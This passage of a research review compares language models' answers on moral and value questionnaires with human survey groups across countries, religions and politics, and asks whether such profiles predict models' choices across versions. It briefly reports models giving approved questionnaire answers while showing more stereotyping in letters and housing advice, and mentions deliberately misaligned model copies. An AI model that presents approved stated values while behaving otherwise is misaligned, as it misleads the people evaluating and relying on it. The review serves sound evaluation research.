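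### Chinese and American respondents

Haslett and colleagues compared ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American companies with people from both countries. For the MFQ-2, they had 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents. They also used answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people to 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. They compared Chinese respondents with the models' answers in Chinese, and American respondents with the models' answers in English.

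All twenty models answered the MFQ-2 more like the Americans. The gap in cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two profiles, averaged 0.175, with no detectable difference by the developer's nationality. On the World Values Survey questions, the gap was 0.30, and Chinese models leaned slightly less towards the Americans, by 0.03.

None of the models closely matched individual Americans. Across all the study's conditions, the similarity between a model and a person averaged 0.21 on the MFQ-2, where 1 means an identical pattern. If that average also holds when models answer for themselves, the similarity is about 0.29 for Americans and 0.12 for Chinese people. Both figures are low partly because each person's answers have quirks that no model could be expected to share.

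The Chinese respondents also varied a lot. Their average MFQ-2 ratings were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. This could explain some of the models' apparent lean, but not all of it, because each of the twenty models leaned much more strongly than the Chinese average did.

Haslett and colleagues removed the foundations one at a time and recalculated the similarities to find out which ones made the models resemble Americans more than Chinese respondents. Only removing care narrowed the gap, by 0.056, or about a third. Americans and models both rated care items above all others, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. The team concludes that care explains the models' greater similarity to Americans, but most of the gap must come from a combination of differences on the other items. Removing either authority or loyalty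 widened the gap.

On the four World Values Survey questions that mattered most, models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, the opposite of what one would expect if they had absorbed Chinese opinion.

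The researchers suggest that English text, which makes up about half of the web, and training for harmlessness both contribute. Chinese companies may also have trained their models on the output of American models. The distillation experiments described earlier show that leanings can pass from one model to another this way, but they don't show that this happened here.

Telling a model that it was Chinese or American made little difference. Giving a model the same nationality as the respondents raised its similarity to them by 0.014 on the MFQ-2, and asking in their language raised it by 0.017. On the World Values Survey, the effects were 0.038 and 0.042. All four effects are small compared with the gaps of 0.175 and 0.30.

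The twenty models include several successive versions: GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 from Anthropic, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 from Alibaba. All of them leaned towards the Americans on the MFQ-2, so none of these updates reversed the direction. It is unclear whether the lean grew or shrank, because the statistical tests pool all the models from each country and never compare one version with the next. The World Values Survey results can't show a trend for GPT either, because the main analysis includes only GPT-4.1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excluded after refusing to answer some of the survey's questions in all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 4 was excluded for the same reason.

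### Education, income and religion in Europe

A country contains people with very different values, and a model may resemble some of them much more than others. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, looked for such differences using European Social Survey responses from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, collected in 2023 and 2024. They asked ten models 47 of the survey's questions in English, 20 times each. Twenty-one of the questions are the portraits from the short Portrait Values Questionnaire, and the others cover topics such as trust, climate change, gender equality and the rights of gay people.

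For each question, the researchers took a model's most common answer and compared it with each person's answer:

agreement = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of options).

If a person chooses option 2 out of 5 and the model chooses option 4, their agreement is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A person's score is the average over all questions that every model answered. Two answers to a five-option question can be at most four steps apart, so the lowest possible agreement is 0.2, and a score of 0.6 shows less agreement than it would on a scale that started at 0.

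Averaged over the ten models, agreement was higher for people with more education, with a noticeable jump from a master's degree to a doctorate. It was also higher for people with higher incomes and white-collar jobs. Agreement was 0.0385 higher for people who felt most comfortable on their household's income than for those who felt least comfortable. It was about 0.01 higher for women than for men.

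Agreement with the models varied most by religion. Muslims had the lowest agreement of any social group, 0.035 below the average, and Protestants scored 0.051 above Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Less religious people agreed with the models more than religious people did. The researchers suspect that these differences come from the questions on gender equality and gay rights, because most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer.

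These differences are consistent but small. One step on a five-option question is worth 0.2, so the gap of 0.051 between Protestants and Muslims is about a quarter of a step per question. Countries differed more, with a gap of 0.09, or a little under half a step, between Swedes, who had the highest agreement, and Bulgarians, who had the lowest.

The countries stayed almost as far apart when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that each country had roughly the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics. Having more graduates and fewer religious people is therefore unlikely to be the only reason Sweden comes first. A person's country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual agreement, depending on the model, at least as much as all 15 social characteristics together. Country and social characteristics combined explained between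 28% and 43%, so most of the variation is between people from the same country with similar social characteristics.

On the Schwartz portraits alone, country explained much less of the variation for the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium 3.5 than it did on the full set of questions, and much less than social characteristics did. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country mattered far more. The full set also covers policies and institutions, so answers to it may reflect a country's current politics as much as its people's values. A claim that a model has Swedish values would therefore need to specify which questions it is based on.

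The study reports less about age and politics. On average, the youngest and oldest people agreed with the models least, but some models' answers were closer to those of the young and others' to those of the old. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) found that loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality rose steadily with age in American and British samples. These scores were about three quarters of a standard deviation higher in the oldest adults than in the youngest, while care was the same at all ages. A model with low loyalty and purity scores on the MFQ-2 would therefore resemble younger adults, but its care score would not indicate an age group.

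On politics, Wightman and colleagues report only that people more interested in politics agreed more with the models. They do not compare left with right, and they left the question about where people place themselves on the left-right scale out of the main analysis because at least one model refused to answer it every time.

### Did newer versions come closer to Europeans?

The European study includes three pairs of successive model versions. The table gives each version's average agreement with all respondents and the standard deviation of its averages for the 30 countries.

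| Versions | Agreement, older then newer | Spread between countries, older then newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 | .591, .581 | .025, .025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 | .703, .745 | .032, .021 |
| DeepSeek V3, V4 | .611, .608 | .023, .023 |

OpenAI's April 2026 version of GPT resembles Europeans slightly less than its December 2025 version, but the decline is within the range that Wightman and colleagues calculate when they allow for variation in the models' answers. The same is true of DeepSeek. Claude's resemblance to Europeans rose by more than this variation can explain.

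But Claude Opus 4.7 often chooses the middle of the scale, which raises its agreement with almost everyone. Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that answers 3 has an average agreement with them of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for a model that answers 1, because 3 is never more than two steps from anyone's answer. That difference of 0.16 is almost four times Claude's rise. Mistral Large, the only other model that the researchers single out for answers near the middle, has the second-highest agreement of the ten.

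Answering in the middle would also explain why countries became more alike in their agreement with Claude. A model that does this agrees most with people who avoid strong answers, whichever side they are on, so national opinion matters less. The newer version may therefore have become less likely to take a position rather than more European. It also refused 20.8% of attempts, compared with 8.5% for Opus 4.6. Comparing the two versions only on questions where both took a side would show whether any real convergence remains.

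### American liberals and conservatives

Language models' questionnaire answers don't consistently resemble those of liberals, though researchers often call the models liberal. Abdulhai and colleagues found that most early GPT-3 engines answered most like conservatives, and *AI Psychometrics* reports that models of that period put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) tested four later models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and Wizard-Vicuna, an open model with few safeguards. They compared the models' pooled answers with those of 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives from the 2009 study by Graham, Haidt and Nosek.

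The models rated agreement with moral statements on a six-point scale, first for themselves, then as a liberal or a conservative, and finally as invented people with backgrounds typical of one side. One conservative character was a 61-year-old Protestant who owned a hardware store in a small town in Iowa. The table shows how many points higher the models scored than the real groups.

| Foundation | Models for themselves, compared with liberals | Models for themselves, compared with conservatives | Conservative characters, compared with conservatives |
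|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 | 1.13 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 | 1.38 |
| Purity | 1.70 | 0.65 | 1.38 |

The models' own answers follow nearly the same pattern across the foundations as conservatives' answers, but are about 0.7 points higher. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that the models match neither liberals nor conservatives, which is true of the raw scores because the models agreed more strongly than both groups on every foundation. Subtracting the average difference for each group removes the models' general readiness to agree and leaves gaps that average 0.12 points for conservatives and 0.52 for liberals.

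Conservatives produce an even profile, but so does a model that agrees with almost any statement, so the resemblance does not make the models conservative. Pairs of contradictory statements would help distinguish conviction from indiscriminate agreement, because a respondent with real convictions should reject one statement in each pair. On the vignettes, however, Kirgis found models more lenient than Americans about violations of the binding foundations, so the political label can depend on the instrument.

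When asked to answer as a liberal, the models came within 0.3 points of real liberals on every foundation, mainly by lowering their purity and authority scores by more than 1.5 points each. When asked to answer as a conservative, they barely changed their answers, and only the drop in fairness was statistically significant. Their answers were most distorted when they played invented characters. Conservative characters scored nearly 1.4 points above real conservatives on both authority and purity, while liberal characters scored about half a point below real liberals on authority. Adding biographical detail made the imitation worse, probably because the models treated details such as religion and schooling as signs of a stereotype.

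The human data are a weakness of the study because they come from volunteers and were already 16 years old when it appeared, and both American parties have changed since. The analysis also pools four models from different families, so it can't show whether any family has moved towards liberals or conservatives.

### How well models estimate other countries' values

For *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026, Aliah Zewail and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the MFQ-2. They repeated every question ten times and compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes (Dolan, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, 2026).

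The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated those in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their estimates were too high for care and authority in Western countries, and too low for equality and purity in most countries. They were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

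The language of the prompts doesn't explain these errors. The team collected new answers from 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, then questioned the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated people outside the West. The same pattern appeared with a second theory of morality, tested with data from 63 countries.

Some of the underestimation may come from differences in how people use rating scales. If Nigerians tend to choose higher numbers than Canadians on all kinds of items, a model that doesn't account for this will underestimate Nigerians' scores on every foundation, even if it ranks the foundations correctly. Centring both the human answers and the estimates would show how much of the error is about moral priorities. Centring can't remove all of the error, because the models' estimates were too high for some foundations and too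 low for others within the same countries.

*GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (2024) suggests how such errors arise. GPT-4's estimates of moral opinion in 63 countries were also more accurate for rich countries than for poor ones. They almost perfectly matched its estimates of how liberal or conservative each country was, whereas actual opinion varied along two dimensions. GPT-4 seems to have placed each country on a single scale and derived the country's moral views from that. This method would give wrong estimates for a country whose people are permissive about one kind of behaviour and strict about another.

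Zewail and colleagues tested three GPT models from 2022 to 2024, so their data could show whether estimates improved from one version to the next. The published summaries describe a bias that the versions share but do not rank the models by accuracy. The newer models therefore still had the bias, but the summaries don't show whether it was smaller than in the older ones.

### Changing the language of the questionnaire

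Prompting a model in a different language changes its profile, but doesn't reliably move it closer to the values of that language's speakers. Meltem Aksoy's *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (December 2024) gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and models from Meta and Mistral in eight languages. According to Haslett and colleagues' summary, the models rated care, loyalty and purity higher in Western languages such as English and French than in Chinese and Japanese. The loyalty result is the reverse of what speakers' values would suggest, because Chinese respondents rate loyalty highly.

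The newer models that Shao and colleagues tested showed the opposite pattern for loyalty and purity. That study used the MFQ-30, so either the questionnaire or the difference in models could explain the disagreement. Giving both questionnaires to GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 in the two languages would show which one does.

In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), care stayed relatively high in most of the languages tested, while the other foundations varied considerably. The researchers treat these profiles as a supplement to their tests of what models decide, not as evidence of a model's underlying morality. Their caution seems right, since a model may answer differently in Arabic because it has learned something about Arabic speakers, or because it has seen less Arabic text and understands the items less well.

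Haslett and colleagues point out that larger and newer models answer ethical dilemmas more consistently across languages. This makes model versions easier to compare, because the choice of language matters less. It also means people who use a model in Chinese or Arabic increasingly get the values it expresses in English.

### Outside the human range

The comparisons so far ask which group a model is closest to. In their survey of 106 models, Zhang and colleagues also asked whether models fall within the human range at all, and concluded that most do not. They treated each country, like each model, as a cloud of points, with one point for each respondent in the country. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between clouds, which is roughly how far one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into another. Its square has two parts:

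distance² = (gap between the centres)² + difference in spread.

The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from their nearest country. Differences in average scores accounted for about 92% of the squared distance between models and countries. The smaller variation in the models' answers contributed only slightly.

National averages lie close together even when individuals differ widely, because each country mixes many kinds of people. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the survey's respondents into five types, which they call archetypes, regardless of country. The table shows each type's share of respondents, its distance from the average person, and how many of the 22 models with published profiles are closest to it.

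| Archetype | Share of respondents | Distance from the average person | Models closest to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | 0.171 | 0 |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | 0.499 | 6 |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | 0.316 | 6 |
| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | 0.322 | 0 |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | 0.691 | 10 |

No model is closest to the most common type. Ten are closest to the rarest, the Dynamic Challenger, whose members score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Zhang and colleagues write that most leading models match this type. Nine of the 12 closed models do, though six of those nine are versions of GPT, and only one of the ten open models does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is closest to the Dynamic Challenger and Claude Opus 4.6 to Conventional Authority, although they share a developer and a version number.

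A model can be far from even its closest type. Gemini 2.5 Pro is closest to Conventional Authority, whose centre is 0.316 from the average person. Gemini is 1.505 from the average person, so it must be at least 1.505 − 0.316 = 1.19 from that centre. This is more than twice the average distance between people, which the researchers report as 0.527. Sixteen of the 22 models are further from the average person than the centre of Dynamic Challenger is, and that type is the most extreme of the five.

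This result is compatible with Haslett and colleagues' finding, because a model can be closer to Americans than to Chinese people and still be far from both. The studies also differ in how they treat a general tendency to agree. Haslett and colleagues removed it from the scores, while Zhang and colleagues left it in, so the latter's types may partly reflect how people use rating scales. Quiet Conformists score low on all ten values, and Dynamic Challengers score high on several at once. A model that calls most things important would therefore resemble Dynamic Challengers more closely, whatever its priorities were. The name "Dynamic Challengers" is also doubtful, given how the study assigned questions to stimulation.

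GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are all closest to the Dynamic Challenger type, although the order of their leading values differs.

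## Do questionnaire profiles predict how models decide when values conflict?

Questionnaire profiles predict models' choices only weakly, on the evidence so far, so comparing profiles across versions can miss a change in behavior or suggest one that makes no practical difference. Two versions could rate loyalty and honesty identically, yet one might advise an employee to report a friend's fraud while the other advises silence. A newer version could rate power lower than its predecessor did and still give the same advice.

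Researchers have looked for a link between ratings and choices across repeated runs of one model, across the values within one profile, and across different models. Comparing generations requires different evidence, showing that when a rating changes between versions, choices change with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model rates universalism 5.5 and benevolence 5.0, but picks universalist options 10% of the time and benevolent ones 15%. In the next version, the universalism rating falls to 5.2 and the share of universalist choices falls to 7%, while both benevolence figures stay the same. The ratings rank the two values in the opposite order from the choices in both versions, but the drop in the universalism rating correctly indicates the drop in universalist choices.

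### GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on two moral foundations instruments

In an early test, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both from 2023, the MFQ-30 and 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes in a single conversation. Each model did this 100 times with the questionnaire first and 100 times with the vignettes first. Removing unusable answers left 189 runs from GPT-4 and 158 from Claude.

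They expected the two instruments to agree because they do in people. Someone who calls loyalty important in the abstract tends to judge disloyal acts more harshly, and the psychologists who wrote the vignettes had used this link to check them. Nunes and colleagues repeated that check with a regression, which predicts the average rating of one kind of vignette from all five questionnaire scores:

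vignette rating = a + b₁ × care + b₂ × fairness + b₃ × loyalty + b₄ × authority + b₅ × purity.

If the questionnaire and the vignettes agree, each foundation's score should help predict ratings of the vignettes about that foundation. In people, the five scores together explained 17% to 38% of the variation in vignette ratings (R² of 0.17 to 0.38), and the matching score always contributed. The scores never explained more than 6% for GPT-4, and at most about 10% for Claude. With this many runs, five unrelated predictors would explain about 3% by chance. The matching score helped only for loyalty in GPT-4 and purity in Claude, and Claude's purity score also predicted ratings of every other kind of vignette.

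The test can't support the researchers' conclusion that the models behaved as hypocrites, professing values they did not apply, because a model could apply its stated values perfectly and still fail. The human regression compares people who hold different values, while the model regression compares repeated runs of the same model, which differ mainly by chance, as they did in Rozen and colleagues' test of Schwartz's circle. The questionnaire came first in 99 of Claude's 158 runs, and Claude gave the same 30 answers in all 99.

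### Schwartz values in everyday dilemmas

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared the order of values within a profile. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote an action for each of Schwartz's ten values in every situation, and the team arranged these actions into 15,000 questions with four options each. In one question, a separated mother complains that her son's father is taking the boy to meet a new girlfriend without consulting her. The four options are to insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to revisit their agreement, focus on her son's enjoyment, or remind the father of the family's traditions.

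Ten models, each from a different family, answered these questions and the 40-item PVQ, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3. A value's dilemma score was the share of all questions on which the model picked the option for that value, minus the 10% expected by chance. The correlation between the ten questionnaire scores and the ten dilemma scores averaged 0.32 for the models, compared with 0.41 for 47 American participants.

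A correlation over ten values is imprecise. By the standard formula, the 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.39 to 0.79, so the small difference between models and people isn't meaningful. The human figure also seems to compare the group's average ratings with its average choices, so it doesn't show whether individuals who rate power more highly also choose it more often.

The dilemma scores correlated at 0.99 or 1.00 between every pair of models, and the models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the human average. The simplest explanation is that the options largely determine the answers. If the action written for power is usually bad advice, almost everyone will avoid it, whatever they think of power. The ten models' questionnaire profiles did differ somewhat, particularly Gemini's, but their dilemma scores were so similar that there was almost no variation for those differences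 to predict.

Huang and colleagues contrast the models' uniformity with the variety among individual people, whose profiles correlated from −0.79 to 0.98. Much of that contrast may arise because there was far less data on each person than on most of the models. Each value appeared in about 43 of the 107 questions a participant answered, so if a participant picked a value a quarter of the time, that rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. For most of the models, each value appeared in 6,000 questions, which cuts the margin to about one point.

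One finding supports using dilemmas rather than questionnaires to compare model versions. Rewording the instructions produced an average relative change of 9.3% in questionnaire scores but only 2.5% in dilemma scores. A difference between two versions' dilemma scores is therefore less likely to come from the wording of the prompt.

### Moral foundations and the advice models give

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 models with one another. The models took the MFQ-30 and then gave advice on 227 dilemmas, each tied to one foundation. In one authority dilemma, an employee whose boss has deliberately left colleagues out of an event wonders whether to tell them. GPT-4o judged whether each piece of advice favoured a particular action, agreeing with human judges 88% of the time. A model's score for a foundation is the share of dilemmas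 on which its advice sided with that foundation.

Across the 16 models that could do both tasks, the rank correlations between questionnaire scores and advice were negative or weakly positive for all five foundations. Models with higher authority scores, for example, did not consistently give more deferential advice. The questionnaires did correlate with one another as they do in people. Models that scored higher on authority also agreed more with patronizing statements about women (a correlation of 0.43). This suggests that models give related answers to related questionnaires, but that those answers don't predict their advice.

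On some foundations, the models' advice scores differed too little for there to be much to predict. On authority, all 16 models scored between 0.23 and 0.34, and a single model's score typically varied by 0.01 to 0.05 between runs. With so few models, a rank correlation also has to reach about 0.5 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The result is strong evidence against a close match between questionnaire and advice, but not against a modest one.

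Differences in content may also matter, as they do between the questionnaire and the vignettes. In one purity dilemma, the choice that favors purity is to confront a family friend who refuses to shower, which has little to do with the questionnaire's items on chastity and God.

Jung and colleagues also found a worse mismatch outside morality. Models that gave less sexist or racist answers to questionnaires tended to show more gender stereotyping in reference letters and more racial bias in housing recommendations. They suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers safety training that an ordinary request for a letter does not. If so, a company could improve a model's questionnaire score between versions without changing the letters it writes.

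The 17 models include Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 at the same size, 70 billion parameters, which allows a comparison of successive versions. (The paper's list of model files gives the 8-billion-parameter file for Llama 3.1 70B, but the two sizes have different scores, so this is probably a slip.)

| Foundation | Advice siding with it, Llama 3.1 70B | Advice siding with it, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
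| Care | 60% | 57% |
| Fairness | 69% | 68% |
| Loyalty | 38% | 40% |
| Authority | 28% | 34% |
| Purity | 57% | 50% |

Care, fairness and loyalty hardly changed. The rise in authority is about four of 60 dilemmas and the fall in purity about three of 44, so a different set of dilemmas might show neither change. The order of the foundations stayed the same, but it depends heavily on which dilemmas are used. Authority came last in all 16 models, perhaps because people who ask strangers online about their boss or parents often have a good reason to disobey.

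### Portraits and conflicts in successive versions

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has the most data on successive model versions. Its ten models include two versions each of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao (from ByteDance), plus Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers took 12 pairs of values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle and wrote three situations for each pair. In one, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse, which sets achievement against benevolence. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each situation. It also rated the models' answers from 1 to 6 on how much each resembled the answer of someone devoted to a given value. Its ratings agreed with those of three human raters about as well as the humans agreed with one another.

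They report how far each value's relative position shifted from the 40-item PVQ to the conflicts, but not a correlation between the two. Benevolence rose by an average of 0.64 points and tradition by 0.78, and both rose in all ten models. Conformity fell by 0.99 and power by 0.38, each in nine models, and universalism fell by 0.53 in eight. They describe this as a shift from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities.

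The pattern may partly reflect which values were paired. The dilemmas set power and achievement only against benevolence and universalism, which models generally favour, and never against tradition or conformity, so models were unlikely to favour power. By contrast, *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) used dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship and relationships, and found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured benevolence significantly less than achievement, security or personal growth. Its four categories are broader than Schwartz's values, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the situations used.

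The published scores also show that versions within the same model family ordered the ten values similarly in the conflicts when nobody assigned them a role. The rank correlation was 0.99 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.00 between DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4-Pro, 0.98 between the two Doubao models and 0.95 between the two Qwen models. Power came last and hedonism second to last in all ten models.

The results change when the models take on a role. Zhang and colleagues also asked each model to advise as someone who favours one side, such as a strategist who wants regional dominance or an environmentalist who opposes it. The table shows scores for power and benevolence, centred on each model's average.

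| Model | Power, no role | Power, role that favours it | Benevolence, no role | Benevolence, role that opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −1.67 | 0.70 | 1.87 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.95 | −0.42 | 1.88 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.55 | 1.82 | 2.02 | −0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −1.61 | 2.42 | 2.36 | −1.98 |
| Qwen3-Max | −1.88 | 2.12 | 2.16 | −1.04 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | −1.66 | 2.21 | 2.11 | −1.36 |
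| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | −1.74 | 2.10 | 2.06 | −1.20 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | −1.66 | −0.59 | 2.04 | 1.21 |

Without a role, the two Doubao models have nearly the same priorities. When given a role that favours power, the older one argues for power but the newer one barely does. GPT changed in the same direction, but less, while DeepSeek became more likely to adopt the assigned view. Two versions with nearly the same default priorities can therefore give very different advice once a user or a company assigns them a character.

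These comparisons use one judge model and 30 to 45 answers per score. The newer Doubao model is also a "Lite" edition, so its place in the product line could matter more than its release date. But a difference of 2.7 points on a six-point scale is too large to attribute to noise with that many answers.

### Choices and free text

Most people ask a chatbot a question and read its reply, without giving it a questionnaire or a fixed list of options. Ratings seem to predict these open replies less well than they predict choices. *STONIC* tested 35 open-weight configurations on 5,144 situations, comparing ratings of single responses, choices between conflicting responses, and free-text answers. The shape of a profile carried over best from ratings to choices and less well to free text.

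Of the 17 model configurations with usable data on behaviour, only ten kept the same relation between ratings and choices across four separate collections of situations. All 17 preferred their own earlier answers to alternatives that the researchers supplied. This shows that models can be consistent across tasks, but the preference could reflect a familiar style as much as a value. The position of the options also changed the choices of all 17.

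In two other comparisons with generated text, short tests were also a poor guide. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, compared the PVQ scores of eight open models with the probability that each model would produce value-laden replies to real users' questions, and concluded that the questionnaires mischaracterize the models. Nair and Wang, in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found that the preferences of five small open models in short answers correlated only weakly with their preferences in long ones, regardless of how many arguments the long answers contained.

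A better way of extracting ratings probably won't make questionnaire profiles predict decisions well. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compared several methods, including reading answer probabilities directly, and found that the values from each method correlated only weakly with the models' preferred actions.

### Do general questions hide the differences between versions?

Profiles may also look stable because the questions are too easy to agree on. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *AdAEM*, argue that many value tests use questions so generic, outdated or familiar from training data that they capture only what all models share. Nearly every assistant will endorse equal opportunity, so a portrait about it can't distinguish between two assistants or between two generations of one model family. Agreement between generations may therefore reflect the choice of portrait more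 than the models' values.

The conflict scores above fit this argument. The two successive GPT versions ordered the ten values almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, from different companies, ordered them exactly alike. Even GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max had a rank correlation of 0.85. The similarity between the GPT versions is therefore weak evidence of continuity within a model family.

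Duan and colleagues' system, AdAEM, generates new questions automatically. It tries out topics on models from different cultures and periods, keeps the topics on which the models' values differ most, and repeats this as new models appear. The team produced 12,310 questions based on Schwartz's theory and tested 16 models with them.

Questions chosen because models disagree will show differences between generations, but they exaggerate how much the models differ on ordinary topics. If the questions change as models develop, a new version's score can't be compared with its predecessor's old one, so researchers would have to give both versions the same fixed set of questions. They could also report results on the general questions, because it would be important to know if a new version had lost values that all models share.

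For *CoopValue*, Tang and Yeh (2026) wrote 1,778 scenarios in which several agents cooperate, covering every possible conflict between two of the ten Schwartz values. In some scenarios the agents return favours, in others they also compete, and in others one helps without reward. Tang and Yeh tested 24 models from eight families and examined how preferences vary with the kind of cooperation. This comparison doesn't show whether versions within a family differ. An average of three models per family would be enough for a first look at that question, provided that the versions didn't also differ in size.

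### How much prediction should one expect?

Defenders of questionnaires can argue that a correlation of 0.3 in models is ordinary, because people's values predict their behaviour only modestly too. In the human data that Nunes and colleagues used for comparison, questionnaire scores explained between 17% and 38% of the variation in people's vignette ratings. People's abstract and concrete judgements can also differ, since someone can value loyalty and still think a particular friend doesn't deserve it.

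The reply is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't restore confidence in the questionnaires. Psychologists have evidence, such as the results of Schwartz's money game, that people's ratings are related to their choices. The comparable evidence for models comes from Jung and colleagues' comparison between models, where the link was weak or reversed. A modest correlation in people also comes from measuring many people, whereas a comparison of model generations usually involves two or three versions.

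Models' choices are only partly predictable, which limits how well any questionnaire could predict them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, ranked each model's values from 90% of its choices and used the ranking to predict the rest. The predictions were right 88% of the time for Grok 4 and 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 64% for GPT-4o and 62% for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) found that choices between Schwartz values form cycles in nearly all the models it tested. No ranking can fully predict choices that form a cycle, so part of the gap between ratings and choices may come from inconsistency in the choices.

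A questionnaire might still detect a change between versions even if it can't predict either version's behaviour. The deliberately misaligned copies of a model described earlier gave different MFQ-2 answers after training that also changed their behaviour, so answers and behaviour can shift together when the change is drastic. A large shift in a questionnaire score, beyond the variation from retesting one version, is therefore a good reason to examine the new version's choices. A stable score is much less informative, because a model can keep giving the approved answer to a familiar statement while its advice changes.

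The forced choices between foundations discussed earlier resemble decisions more than ratings do, but they also offer a fixed list of options and assign the model no role. The Doubao results suggest that any comparison of model versions should include both free replies and assigned roles.

One could use the data from Zhang, Xiao and colleagues to test directly whether changes in PVQ scores between model versions track changes in conflict scores. This would mean subtracting the older model's scores from the newer one's on both measures, for each of the four pairs of versions, and correlating the two sets of differences. Four pairs and ten values would give 40 differences per measure, but these are not independent, because a centred score can only rise if another falls. The default conflict scores also changed so little that noise might hide a real link. Adding the scores from assigned roles,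 where the versions differed most, would make the test more demanding.
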